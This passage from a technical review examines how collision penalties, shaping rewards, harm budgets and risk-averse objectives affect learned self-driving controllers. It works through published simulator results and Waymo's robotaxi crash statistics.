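The target is stricter than what society seems to tolerate. Knox and colleagues treat their figures for human drivers as very rough bounds on that tolerance, because the US lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive but bans drunk driving. Going by their numbers, a drunk teenager has a collision about every 2,000 km and a sober one about every 75,000 km, which would put the penalty between 20,000 and 750,000 points in this example.

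They also suggest expressing the whole objective in money, to replace arbitrary weights with values people already use. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020. If the 10 km trip is worth $20, the 5-million-point penalty amounts to $1 million per collision. A designer could ask whether the average collision does that much damage, given that most collisions kill nobody.

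### Learners that refuse to move

The main objection to large penalties is that they can stop a controller from learning to drive at all. Under the 5-million-point penalty, a controller that crashes on one trip in 10 early in training would average about −500,000 points per trip, while parking would score zero. The controller would therefore learn to stay parked and get no more driving practice.

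*DriveMind* (2025) describes baseline controllers that lost 1 point for a collision, got nothing for anything else, and converged on speeds near zero. The penalty was tiny, but they had nothing to gain by moving. Another baseline earned points for driving forward, but its large safety penalties still made it overly conservative.

Knox and colleagues answer that training can start with a policy that already drives well enough, or with a small collision weight that rises to its true value. In the 10 km example, a policy that crashes every 100 km breaks even with parking at a penalty of 1,000 points, so a larger penalty would teach it to park. Once the policy averages 10,000 km per crash, the break-even penalty rises to 100,000 points. The designer wants the same thing from the finished car throughout, but the useful penalty depends on the learner's skill, as *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*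 found for simulated robots.

A small penalty that never rises has the opposite problem. *BXRL* (2026) describes one training run in a highway simulator. The agent first learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, which raised its survival rate from 0.04 to 0.37 within a million steps and to 0.85 by four million. Then it learned to speed up and crashed more often, because the reward for the extra speed exceeded the penalty for the extra collisions.

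Raising the weight gradually is sensible, but Knox and colleagues leave showing that it works to later research. One difficulty is that a policy that meets a strict safety target rarely crashes in training. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained driving agents for 2 billion steps of a tenth of a second, or about 55,000 hours of driving. At an average of 30 km/h, a policy that met the 500,000 km target would crash only about three times in that time. So few crashes would provide very little evidence about which of the policy's habits led to them.

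### Hints about how to drive

Raising the weight gradually is a form of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards that help the learner but are not part of what the designer wants. People want a car to arrive without hitting anyone. Staying near the middle of the lane usually helps it do that, but the car should leave the middle to avoid a child in the road.

Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers used rewards that gave the car hints about how to drive, as well as rewarding outcomes. Two more were arguable cases, and the other four gave no such hints. The hints included keeping to the lane centre, overtaking, steering straight and not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. None of the eight closely studied papers that used hints separated them from the true objective.

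The distinction matters because a controller can earn points for following a hint, such as staying in the lane centre, at the expense of the outcome. Staying in the lane centre is not worthwhile for its own sake, whatever weight it is given. Real goals, such as saving fuel and avoiding a crash, can also conflict, but with the right weights, trading one against the other leaves people better off on balance.

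Some kinds of shaping are safe in the technical sense that they don't change which policies are best. One method scores every position on the road, then adds each rise in the score to the car's reward and subtracts each fall, so a car that drives in circles gains nothing. Temporarily reducing the collision weight is also safe, provided training continues after the weight reaches its true value. Hints that stay in the reward permanently usually lack this guarantee. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This can fit the reward to one learning algorithm and one amount of training.

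Hints can also make a controller stay still, a failure that people blame on large penalties. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained controllers in CARLA with Roach, a popular reward that gives the car points for matching a recommended speed. At a red light the recommended speed is zero, so a stationary car earns full points. Some controllers learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. With larger batches of training data, the controller stayed still on many routes because it could earn the points for position and heading without driving.

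Jaeger and colleagues' own reward gives points only for the share of the route completed, up to 100, and reduces them for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the run and subtracts 1 point. The reward contains no hints about how to drive, but it fails the parking check badly, because crashing halfway scores about 49 and staying parked scores 0. They chose the small penalty so that, early in training, the agent would not lose points for starting to drive. CARLA's official driving score, which their reward follows closely, also awards points for a route that ends in a crash.

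The resulting controller still drove much more safely than the one trained with Roach. Its driving score was 64 out of 100 against 22, and its rate of collisions with vehicles was 0.36 against 2.42. Much of that gain came from using 30 times as much training data. With equal data, and each reward at its better batch size, the scores were 38 against 34. A planner that followed fixed rules did better than both controllers, with a score of 73 and a vehicle collision rate of 0.18. However, it had advance information about the test scenarios and averaged 12.5 km/h against the learned controller's 16.4.

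### Penalising danger before the crash

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, take up a failure that Knox and colleagues identified. If waiting loses points, a car stuck behind an obstacle may eventually do better by driving into it. Their remedy is a penalty for getting dangerously close, which gives the learner a warning before any collision:

$$P = \left[\left(\frac{|d_x|-c_x}{r_x}\right)^{m_x} + \left(\frac{|d_y|-c_y}{r_y}\right)^{m_y} + 1\right]^{-4}$$

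Here $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the lengthwise and sideways distances between the centres of the two vehicles, $c_x$ and $c_y$ are the distances at which they would touch, and $r_x$ and $r_y$ are the clearances the designer wants. The exponents $m_x$ and $m_y$ are 2 or 4, depending on which direction matters more. The penalty is 1 at the point of contact. For a car directly behind another, it is 0.78 at half the desired clearance, 0.06 at the full clearance and almost zero at twice that. The contours of equal penalty are roughly elliptical, so Abouelazm and colleagues call the function an ellipsoid.

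The reward uses this formula twice. One version has fixed clearances of 2 m lengthwise and 0.5 m sideways. The other uses worst-case stopping distances, which assume the car accelerates for 0.3 seconds before it brakes. At 4 m/s, this gives a desired clearance of 5.7 m from a stationary obstacle. For vehicles on crossing paths, the second version uses the time left before a collision, with a penalty that starts at 7 seconds and peaks at 0.7. Only the most dangerous nearby vehicle or obstacle counts.

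One study compared three controllers trained in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights. The first baseline was rewarded for making progress and obeying traffic rules, and the second was also rewarded for driving style and comfort. The third controller had the same rewards as the second, plus a risk penalty. All three were also rewarded for arriving and penalized for colliding or leaving the road. They were tested at three junctions not used in training, with traffic at 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles.

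| Traffic density | Reward | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Rules and progress | 34.2% | 42.5% | 23.2% | 0.57 |
| 50% | Plus style and comfort | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% | 0.72 |
| 50% | Plus risk penalty | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% | 0.79 |
| 75% | Rules and progress | 26.6% | 55.6% | 17.7% | 0.49 |
| 75% | Plus style and comfort | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% | 0.60 |
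| 75% | Plus risk penalty | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 0.71 |
| 100% | Rules and progress | 21.2% | 61.9% | 16.7% | 0.43 |
| 100% | Plus style and comfort | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% | 0.52 |
| 100% | Plus risk penalty | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% | 0.63 |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that the risk penalty reduces collisions by 21% on average. This matches the drop in percentage points from the second baseline, but the relative reduction is larger, at about 42%. The share of runs that ended off the road also rose from almost zero to between 7% and 13%, which cancels nearly half of the gain. The researchers describe this as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and finishing the task.

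The more cautious controllers completed more trips here. Average speed rose slightly in light traffic and fell by about 4% in the heaviest. When a third or more of all runs end in a collision, preventing collisions is also the easiest way to complete more trips, but this may not hold for a controller that rarely crashes.

Abouelazm and colleagues don't give the length of a step or of the route, and the indifference test needs both. Arriving earns 25 or 50 points, a collision subtracts 25 to 50 depending on speed, and progress earns up to 1 point per step. At 4 m/s, a collision subtracts about 42 points. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and the car incurs no risk penalty before the crash, driving half of a 50 m route earns about the same amount. On any longer route, a car that crashed halfway would then score higher than one that stayed parked. With one-second steps, the route would have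 to be longer than 500 m for this to happen.

It is also unclear whether the new reward removes the failure that motivated it. Running out of time carries no penalty, but a stationary car loses 0.125 points per step under the driving-style term. Without discounting, it would lose 25 points after 200 steps, as much as in a very slow collision. With a discount factor of 0.99, it could never lose more than 12.5 points by waiting, so waiting would be better than such a collision. The published description gives neither the discount factor nor the time limit.

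### Other recent rewards

Small collision penalties are still common. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and deducts 50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, although it also sets a separate limit on harm. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a much larger penalty of about 3,000. The indifference point, however, also depends on how much reward the car receives for driving.

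Hints are also still common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists penalties for jerky steering, rewards for keeping a time gap behind the car in front, and a bonus for every step without a collision, which a car would also earn while parked.

In some recent work the low penalties are deliberate. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give each car 0.25 points per waypoint and draw its collision weight at random between 0 and 1, so that the simulator has different kinds of drivers. At 10 m/s and a weight near the middle of that range, the penalty for a crash equals the reward for four waypoints.

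Other designs change what happens after a crash. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) halts the car where it crashed, so the car also loses the rewards it could have earned later. This makes crashing worse than driving on, but not necessarily worse than parking. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and a collision replaces the return for the whole stretch with −5. The car gets no credit for progress just before the crash but keeps what it earned in earlier stretches.

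Agents can learn to avoid collisions even when the penalty for crashing is smaller than the reward for arriving. Cornelisse and colleagues gave their agents 1 point for reaching a goal and deducted 0.75 for a collision, after which the agent could continue. An agent that crashed once and still arrived would score 0.25, more than one that stayed parked. Yet in 10,000 unseen traffic scenes, each nine seconds long and without pedestrians, only 0.44% of agents collided and 99.8% reached their goals. Crashing still lowered an agent's score, and in most scenes the agent could reach its goal without doing so.

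The indifference point matters for the crash risk that remains after training, which an agent can avoid only by not driving. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that their agents crash about once every 30 minutes, which is 25 km at 50 km/h. They cite human rates of one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco and one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the US. Their objective gives these agents close to the maximum score. Under the penalty in the 10 km example, the same agents would earn about 250 points between crashes and lose 5 million in each one, so parking would score far better.

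## A driving agent trained under a limit on harm to others

EthicAR, a driving agent that Li and Okhrin introduced in 2025, learns to drive within a limit on estimated harm. During training, software estimates how likely each planned manoeuvre is to hit someone and how badly everyone involved would be injured. This measure is more detailed than a fixed collision penalty, which deducts the same amount for a scrape at walking pace and a fatal crash, whoever gets hurt. All the evidence about EthicAR comes from a simulator that recreates recorded traffic.

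### From a planned path to a risk score

EthicAR chooses a target speed of up to 80 km/h, a sideways shift, and a time of up to 2 seconds for the manoeuvre. Software with fixed rules turns these choices into a smooth path and steers the vehicle along it. The risk score applies to the planned path, so it covers at most the next 2 seconds.

Scoring a path requires predicting where other road users will be. A separate neural network predicts the movements of nearby vehicles. For pedestrians and cyclists, the software adds random noise to their actual movements in the recording, which a car on a real road could not do because it has no record of what will happen next. The agent never receives these predictions as input. They affect only the cost it learns from, so the trained agent could drive without them.

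At each moment along the path, the software checks whether the car's outline would overlap the predicted outline of another road user. If not, the collision probability is zero. If the outlines overlap, the probability is

$$P = e^{-D^2/2}$$

where D is the distance between the car's planned position and the other road user's predicted position, measured in standard deviations of the prediction. P is 1 when the two positions coincide, 0.61 at one standard deviation and 0.14 at two. Strictly speaking, this is the chance that the other road user ends up at least that far from where the network expects, which is only a stand-in for the chance of a collision. The overlap check also means that a plan to pass a cyclist with a few centimetres to spare has a risk of zero.

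Severity depends on how abruptly a collision would change someone's speed. For two road users A and B with masses $m_A$ and $m_B$, the change for A is

$$\Delta v_A = w \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

Here w is their relative speed at the moment of impact, which depends on how fast each is moving and on the angle between their directions. The fraction gives the larger share of the change to the lighter party. A formula from an earlier path planner by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp then converts the change into a harm score between 0 and 1:

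$$H = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,4.457-0.177\,\Delta v-c}}$$

where c is 0.244 for a side impact and −0.431 for a rear impact.

If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. With speeds in metres per second and the side-impact value of c, the harm is 0.074 for the pedestrian and 0.016 for the car. At an impact speed of 20 m/s, the pedestrian's harm rises to 0.30 but the car's only to 0.017.

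The risk at each moment is P × H, and the risk of the whole path is the highest risk at any moment along it. Every encounter has two such risks, one for the car's occupants and one for the other road user.

### Whose risk counts

Public debate about the ethics of driverless cars has often focused on dilemmas in which the car must hit someone and choose whom. Li and Okhrin argue that this distracts from everyday choices that expose people to small risks, such as how closely to follow a cyclist or whether to yield. A designer still has to decide how to add up those risks when they fall on different people.

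EthicAR's cost has three parts with equal weights:

- the average risk across all road users, including the car's occupants
- the average difference in risk between each pair of road users
- the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely the collision

The worst-harm part doesn't fall when a collision becomes less likely. The agent can reduce it by slowing down or by choosing a path with no predicted overlap. (Li and Okhrin report that the cost is close to zero most of the time, so harm presumably counts only when outlines overlap.)

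The inequality part can change which manoeuvre scores best. In the hypothetical example below, the worst possible harm is the same for all three plans, so only the first two parts affect their ranking.

| Plan | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Pedestrian's risk | Average risk | Average difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.107 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
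| C | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Plan B has the lowest cost even though its total risk is 25% higher than plan A's, because everyone shares the risk equally. Many people would accept that trade for the cyclist's sake. Plan C is harder to defend. It differs from plan A only in exposing the pedestrian to some risk, which helps nobody, yet its cost is lower. The cost always falls when the safest person's risk rises slightly and nothing else changes, because the average difference falls by twice as much as the average risk rises. Philosophers call this problem levelling down. Li and Okhrin don't report whether their agent ever behaves this way.

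The cost weights all road users equally, though Li and Okhrin note that a designer could give pedestrians and cyclists extra weight. For comparison, they also trained agents in a "selfish" mode, where the cost is the average risk that other road users impose on the car.

A selfish agent still has a reason to avoid crashes, because the two parties to a collision have the same probability of being in it and differ only in how much harm they suffer. That difference is small between two similar cars, so protecting one mostly protects the other. In the pedestrian example, the pedestrian's harm is about 5 times the car's at 10 m/s and 17 times at 20 m/s, so a selfish agent has the weakest incentive to slow down for the people its speed endangers most.

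### Replaying dangerous moments

EthicAR learns from a store of past driving moments, which the training algorithm samples repeatedly. In recorded traffic, almost all of these moments are safe. If the algorithm sampled them evenly, the agent would rarely revisit the few dangerous ones.

The remedy is to sample a moment more often when the agent's predictions about it were badly wrong. One estimator predicts future reward and another predicts future harm. Each moment's priority is a weighted sum of their errors, with more weight on the larger error. Suppose the reward estimate is off by 1 and the harm estimate by 4 in a near-collision. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the priority is 3.4. A quiet moment with errors of 1 and 0.1 has a priority of 0.85. If sampling is proportional to priority, the algorithm revisits the near-collision four times as often.

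Oversampling would make danger seem more common than it is, so the algorithm gives frequently sampled moments less weight in each update. This correction grows stronger as training continues. The agent also has a memory of recent observations, because a single snapshot doesn't show whether a nearby car has been braking.

### What the budget achieved

Li and Okhrin used 1,300 training scenarios from Waymo's open dataset, which contains recordings from six US cities, and held out 75 more for testing. Each agent trained for 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 42 hours of driving. Li and Okhrin tried harm budgets of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.6, which the training algorithm enforced with a Lagrange multiplier.

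The budget's units are hard to interpret. For the car and the pedestrian at 10 m/s, with a certain collision ahead and nobody else nearby, one step of the plan has a cost of 0.59 if the worst-harm part enters the cost unmodified. That is almost the whole of the tightest budget. At 20 m/s the cost is about 2.5. Few people could judge whether 0.6 is an acceptable level of harm without a calculation like this, although a budget is supposed to make that level explicit.

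The table gives the average risk scores in the 75 test scenarios, with their spreads. The agent with no risk cost still had ordinary collision penalties in its reward.

| Agent | Budget | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | – | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
| Risk cost as a penalty | – | 0.158 ± 0.135 | 0.045 ± 0.015 |
| EthicAR | 1.0 | 0.099 ± 0.076 | 0.031 ± 0.012 |
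| EthicAR | 0.75 | 0.088 ± 0.088 | 0.031 ± 0.017 |
| EthicAR | 0.6 | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |
| Selfish EthicAR | 1.0 | 0.119 ± 0.116 | 0.025 ± 0.011 |
| Selfish EthicAR | 0.75 | 0.157 ± 0.131 | 0.044 ± 0.023 |
| Selfish EthicAR | 0.6 | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |

Subtracting the risk cost from the reward reduced the risk to others by 60%, and the tightest budget reduced it by 82%. The spreads are large, and Li and Okhrin don't specify what variation they measure. If they measure variation across the 75 scenarios, the gap between 0.158 and 0.071 is about five standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is much less certain if they measure variation between training runs.

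The scores are better for ranking agents than for estimating injury. The agent with no risk cost averages 0.398, but under the severity formula, even a side impact that is certain to happen reaches that risk only if it changes someone's speed by about 77 km/h. The average is therefore probably a peak value or a sum over several people.

Li and Okhrin report results for three budgets but only one version of the penalty. A larger harm weight might have reduced risk as much as the budget did, so the result doesn't show that budgets are better than penalties in general.

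Agents did not always keep to their budgets. In training with a budget of 1.0, all the agents converged to similar rewards, but only the full version of EthicAR stayed within its budget. The version without the special replay struggled to learn from a cost that was nearly always zero. The version without the memory kept the cost fairly low but still exceeded the budget. In testing, tightening the budget from 0.75 to 0.6 raised this agent's risk to others from 0.145 to 0.213.

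Selfish EthicAR also exposed other people to much less risk than the agent with no risk cost, as the shared collision probability would suggest. Li and Okhrin conclude that consideration for others makes the car itself safer. EthicAR's own risk was lower than the selfish version's at budgets of 0.6 and 0.75, but higher at 1.0. The two versions also measure cost differently, so the same budget isn't equally strict for both. The results aren't broken down by type of road user, so they don't show whether selfish driving was worse for pedestrians.

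Li and Okhrin also examined dangerous moments, when the car was less than 2 seconds from a collision and the risk to others exceeded 0.25. EthicAR had three such moments with the tightest budget, and the agent with no risk cost had the most.

Four scenarios examined in detail show how EthicAR achieved this. On a narrow road with congested oncoming traffic, the other agents tried to overtake a cyclist with little room, while EthicAR stayed behind. When another car turned into its path, EthicAR gave way even though it had the right of way. The agent with no risk cost and the one without special replay both hit that car. The risk score does not depend on fault, so the agent has as much incentive to avoid a crash that another driver would cause as one it would cause itself.

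Staying behind a cyclist and giving way both take time, but neither the main results nor the appendix includes arrival rates, travel times or overall collision rates. The similar rewards in training suggest that caution did not ruin performance, since the reward includes speed, progress and arrival. But the combined reward doesn't show completion or travel time separately, so it is unknown how caution affected task completion. Comfort was the only driving quality measured directly, and acceleration stayed within comfortable limits for all agents.

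### How much caution the reward supplies

Without the budget, EthicAR's reward tolerates an extremely high crash rate. It gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle. If we give a parked car 0 points and ignore the rewards for speed and progress, the indifference test from the previous section gives 10/25 = 0.4 successful trips per crash. Counting the half trip before the crash, that is one collision per 0.9 trip lengths. For a pedestrian or cyclist, where the deduction is 15, the figure is 1.1 trip lengths. (This is arithmetic from the published reward, not a test that Li and Okhrin ran.)

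Including the speed reward makes the result worse. At the desired speed, the car earns 0.7 points per step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the car makes up the 10-point penalty in under 1.5 seconds, so on most routes crashing halfway would score higher than staying parked. Nearly all of the agent's caution therefore has to come from the budget. The failures of the two reduced versions are more worrying for this reason, since an agent that can't learn to stay within its budget has little else to restrain it.

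### Planning for the worst quarter of outcomes

Other recent papers do report completion and speed alongside safety. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, trained a car to cross simulated junctions without traffic lights. Their system, RUDC, maximises the average return over the worst quarter of outcomes (CVaR with α = 0.25). A run-time filter then makes the smallest change to the chosen steering and acceleration that keeps the car a safe distance from other vehicles and the road edge.

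Arriving earns 50 points and a collision loses 50. If we ignore the smaller terms and score parking as 0, an agent maximising its average return would drive rather than park at any crash probability below 50%. Under CVaR the threshold is 12.5%, because at that probability half of the worst quarter of outcomes are crashes. This threshold is four times as strict but still far too lenient for a public road.

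The filter tightens when the agent is more uncertain. Five separately trained estimators predict the outcome of each action, and uncertainty is higher when they disagree or when the predicted bad outcomes vary widely. The filter allows some slack except in the most uncertain 5% of cases, and tightens twice as fast in the most uncertain 2.5%. Li and colleagues tested versions with different parts removed, in ordinary traffic and in left turns across dense traffic. The violations they report include collisions and traffic offences.

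| Version | Traffic | Violations | Arrived | Got stuck | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Ordinary | 21.1% | 75.4% | 3.5% | 8.5 m/s |
| Several estimators, no CVaR or filter | Ordinary | 15.2% | 78.9% | 5.9% | 7.9 m/s |
| CVaR, no filter | Ordinary | 10.1% | 89.4% | 0.1% | 7.8 m/s |
| Fixed filter | Ordinary | 4.6% | 9.2% | 86.2% | 3.8 m/s |
| CVaR and adjustable filter | Ordinary | 4.5% | 92.3% | 3.2% | 7.3 m/s |
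| Standard agent | Dense | 35.3% | 61.3% | 3.3% | 8.7 m/s |
| Several estimators, no CVaR or filter | Dense | 28.5% | 73.2% | 4.5% | 8.1 m/s |
| CVaR, no filter | Dense | 15.5% | 83.3% | 1.2% | 7.5 m/s |
| Fixed filter | Dense | 3.4% | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.2 m/s |
| CVaR and adjustable filter | Dense | 7.9% | 86.3% | 5.8% | 6.7 m/s |

In ordinary traffic, adding CVaR cut violations by a third with almost no loss of speed. In dense traffic, it nearly halved them but made the car 7% slower. The adjustable filter halved the remaining violations in both settings and reduced speed by a further 6% in ordinary traffic and 11% in dense traffic. The full system was 14% slower than the standard agent in ordinary traffic and 23% slower in dense traffic, but it completed many more trips.

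In ordinary traffic, the fixed filter made the car so cautious that it got stuck on 86% of trips, yet its violation rate was no better than the full system's. The filter was active during training, so the car barely moved and got little practice at crossing junctions. Large collision penalties can stop a car from learning to drive in the same way.

Too small an α had a similar effect. When Li and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 1, the agent treated normal situations as hazardous and froze at the most cautious settings. It committed more violations at α = 1, which gives the ordinary average.

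The mathematical safety guarantee of a barrier-based filter like this one holds only under certain assumptions. This filter assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, and even the fixed version had violations. Relaxing the filter when the agent is confident weakens the guarantee further, and the agent may be wrong even when it is confident.

### Choosing between candidate paths

CVaR can also help a car choose between paths that another program has proposed. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to DrivoR, a planner that uses camera images to propose 64 paths and selects the one with the best predicted score. RiSE-Drive keeps the cameras and the proposals but changes how the planner selects a path. It learns from labelled outcomes instead of by trial and error.

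For each path, the system predicts four ways the scene could develop and estimates a range of outcomes. The path's score is half the average outcome plus half the average of the worst fifth (α = 0.2), minus a small penalty for variation across the four futures.

The main test uses recorded scenes in which other road users don't react to the car. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.9 to 99.5 out of 100, so roughly half of the remaining failures disappeared. The progress score fell from 89.1 to 88.7, still above the recorded human drivers' 87.5. On a harder test with altered scenes, the collision score rose from 90.2 to 91.5 and progress fell from 70.0 to 68.7. Zhao and colleagues don't report speed, so progress is the closest measure of how much caution slowed the car.

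Zhao and colleagues also used a simulator in which the car's actions affect what it sees next. Average route completion was almost unchanged, at 50.1% against 49.8%, but it fell from 80.9% to 76.5% on easy routes and rose from 50.5% to 53.3% on medium ones. This fits the pattern in RUDC's results, where caution helps a car finish when crashes are what usually stop it, but slows it down when there is little danger to avoid. The simulator's combined driving score rose from 35.7 to 39.5, but they don't give a separate collision rate for the simulator.

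Most of the improvement came from better prediction of how each path might turn out. Zhao and colleagues started with a simplified scorer and added one component at a time. The collision score in the main test rose from 98.4 to 99.5, and the switch to risk-averse selection accounted for only the last 0.2 points.

### A limit on predicted risk

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu et al., 2025) presents GTR2L, a system that limits the risk predicted for a car's next few steps. GTR2L learns a model of traffic that accounts for how drivers respond to one another. It combines the predicted chance of a collision or red-light violation with the model's uncertainty, weighted 90:10, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to keep the result below 0.5. When uncertainty is high, it predicts fewer steps ahead, because errors accumulate.

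The limit seems loose, since an agent could meet it with a predicted 50% chance of a violation. The reward also does little to discourage collisions, since reaching the goal earns 100 points and a collision loses 1. However, the training method also deters violations by replacing the estimated value of what follows each one with a large negative number. A formula sets this number from the highest and lowest possible rewards, so that an unsafe course of action should score worse than a safe one. This avoids choosing a collision penalty by hand.

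Hu and colleagues tested GTR2L in a traffic simulator on a long route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway. They don't list speeds for this test, but their overall driving score gives 80% weight to success rate and 20% to average speed as a share of the maximum allowed. The speeds in the last column are calculated from that formula and could be off by 4 or 5 percentage points because of rounding.

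| Controller | Collided | Arrived without a violation | Implied average speed, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 32% | 46% | 41% |
| Standard learned agent | 24% | 72% | 62% |
| Learned agent with an ordinary harm budget | 17% | 81% | 56% |
| GTR2L | 5% | 95% | 70% |

On these figures, GTR2L was both the safest and the fastest, while the ordinary harm budget may have reduced speed a little. (The accompanying text gives GTR2L a collision rate below 1%, but its 95% success rate fits the table's 5%.) The speeds implied for the long route are somewhat doubtful, because the published scores for a test with two sets of traffic lights can't follow the stated formula. For that test, the same calculation gives the standard agent an average speed of 124% of the maximum allowed, which is impossible.

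On the test with traffic lights, GTR2L had a collision rate of 3% and a success rate of 96%, while the standard agent had a collision rate of 26% and a success rate of 74%. The controller with fixed rules also had a collision rate of 3%, and its success rate was 93%, so GTR2L was safer than the fixed rules only on the more complicated route.

Caution did reduce speed in a different simulator, where Hu and colleagues tested a left turn across traffic with pedestrians crossing. The standard agent had the highest average speed but collided much more often than GTR2L. Ten licensed drivers who took the same test on a driving simulator also drove relatively slowly, and they accelerated less smoothly than GTR2L.

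As with RiSE-Drive, prediction made a large difference. GTR2L collided in 6% of runs late in training on the long route. Removing the part that models how drivers respond to one another raised that rate by 5 percentage points, and removing the adjustable safety margin around other vehicles raised it by 3.5. A car that predicts traffic more accurately can be cautious only when necessary, whereas a wider margin everywhere also slows it down when the road is clear.

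## Robotaxis on public roads: crash rates and needless stops

Companies that run driverless taxis don't publish the full objectives their cars follow, and crash rates also depend on sensors, maps, hand-written rules, the choice of streets and the staff who help the cars remotely. Outsiders therefore can't attribute a low crash rate to one reward term. But road results come from real traffic and include real injuries, and they show what happens around a car that stops when it shouldn't.

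### Waymo's experiment with collision penalties

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published some research on how a harm penalty changes a learned driver. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) starts from imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy human drivers. Copying works well in common situations, but the policy has few examples of rare and dangerous ones, and its training doesn't penalize a collision more than any other departure from what the human did.

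Their remedy was to maximise a mixture of reward and imitation:

$$\max_\pi \; E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + w\, E_{\text{human data}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here r is the reward at each step, γ is the discount factor and w is the weight on imitation. The second term grows as the policy gives a higher probability to the action a that the human took in situation s.

The reward contains only penalties. One starts when the car comes within 1 m of another vehicle and reaches 1 point at contact. The other starts 1 m inside the edge of the road and reaches 2 points at 1 m beyond it. A car driving on a clear road and a parked car both score zero, the best possible result. Driving therefore never scores higher than parking, a comparison Knox and colleagues used to test other rewards. The incentive to move has to come from the human examples.

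The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. A separate classifier ranked the segments by how likely another Waymo planner was to crash or nearly crash in them, and training worked best on the hardest tenth. In the simulator, other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. Any collision or departure from the road counted as a failure.

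| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Penalties only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and penalties | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better form of imitation. Across all segments it failed slightly more often, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. It also covered 9 percentage points less of the human driver's distance. Lu and colleagues found that a large reward for progress made the car less safe, but a small one recovered much of that distance with little loss of safety, which suggests that some of the lost progress had done very little to prevent failures.

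They also sorted 40 failures from each method by cause. In 15 of the combined method's failures, a replayed vehicle hit the car after the car left its recorded path, compared with 6 for imitation. A real driver might have braked, so the simulator probably overstates this problem. But hesitation can also cause real crashes. In one example, the car trained on penalties alone slows down inside a junction and another vehicle hits it from behind.

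Lu and colleagues don't say whether Waymo's taxis use this method. Their experiment shows that a collision penalty can make a learned driver safer in hard situations, but we can't use it to explain Waymo's record on the road.

### Crashes per mile

Waymo's latest analysis compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, covering more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026. According to the company's figures, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, even those in which another driver hits a robotaxi that has stopped needlessly. Any extra crashes that caution causes in this way have been too few to cancel the benefit.

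Serious crashes are rare, so the largest reported reduction is based on only a few events. In an earlier update, at 170 million miles, Waymo reported a 92% reduction and estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every 8 days while driving a little over 4 million miles a week. That is one crash prevented per 4.6 million miles, which implies about 40 crashes for human drivers over 170 million miles and 3 for Waymo. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance. If we treat the human rate as exact, this gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 78% to 98% for the reduction. The result is strong, but with so few crashes, the difference between 92% in one update and 94% in the next is too small to be meaningful.

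Waymo's figures for people outside cars are based on similarly small counts. On its safety page, Waymo reports 87 fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 93%. That implies about 7 crashes, compared with 94 for human drivers. The same calculation gives 9 compared with 65 for cyclists, and 8 compared with 44 for motorcyclists.

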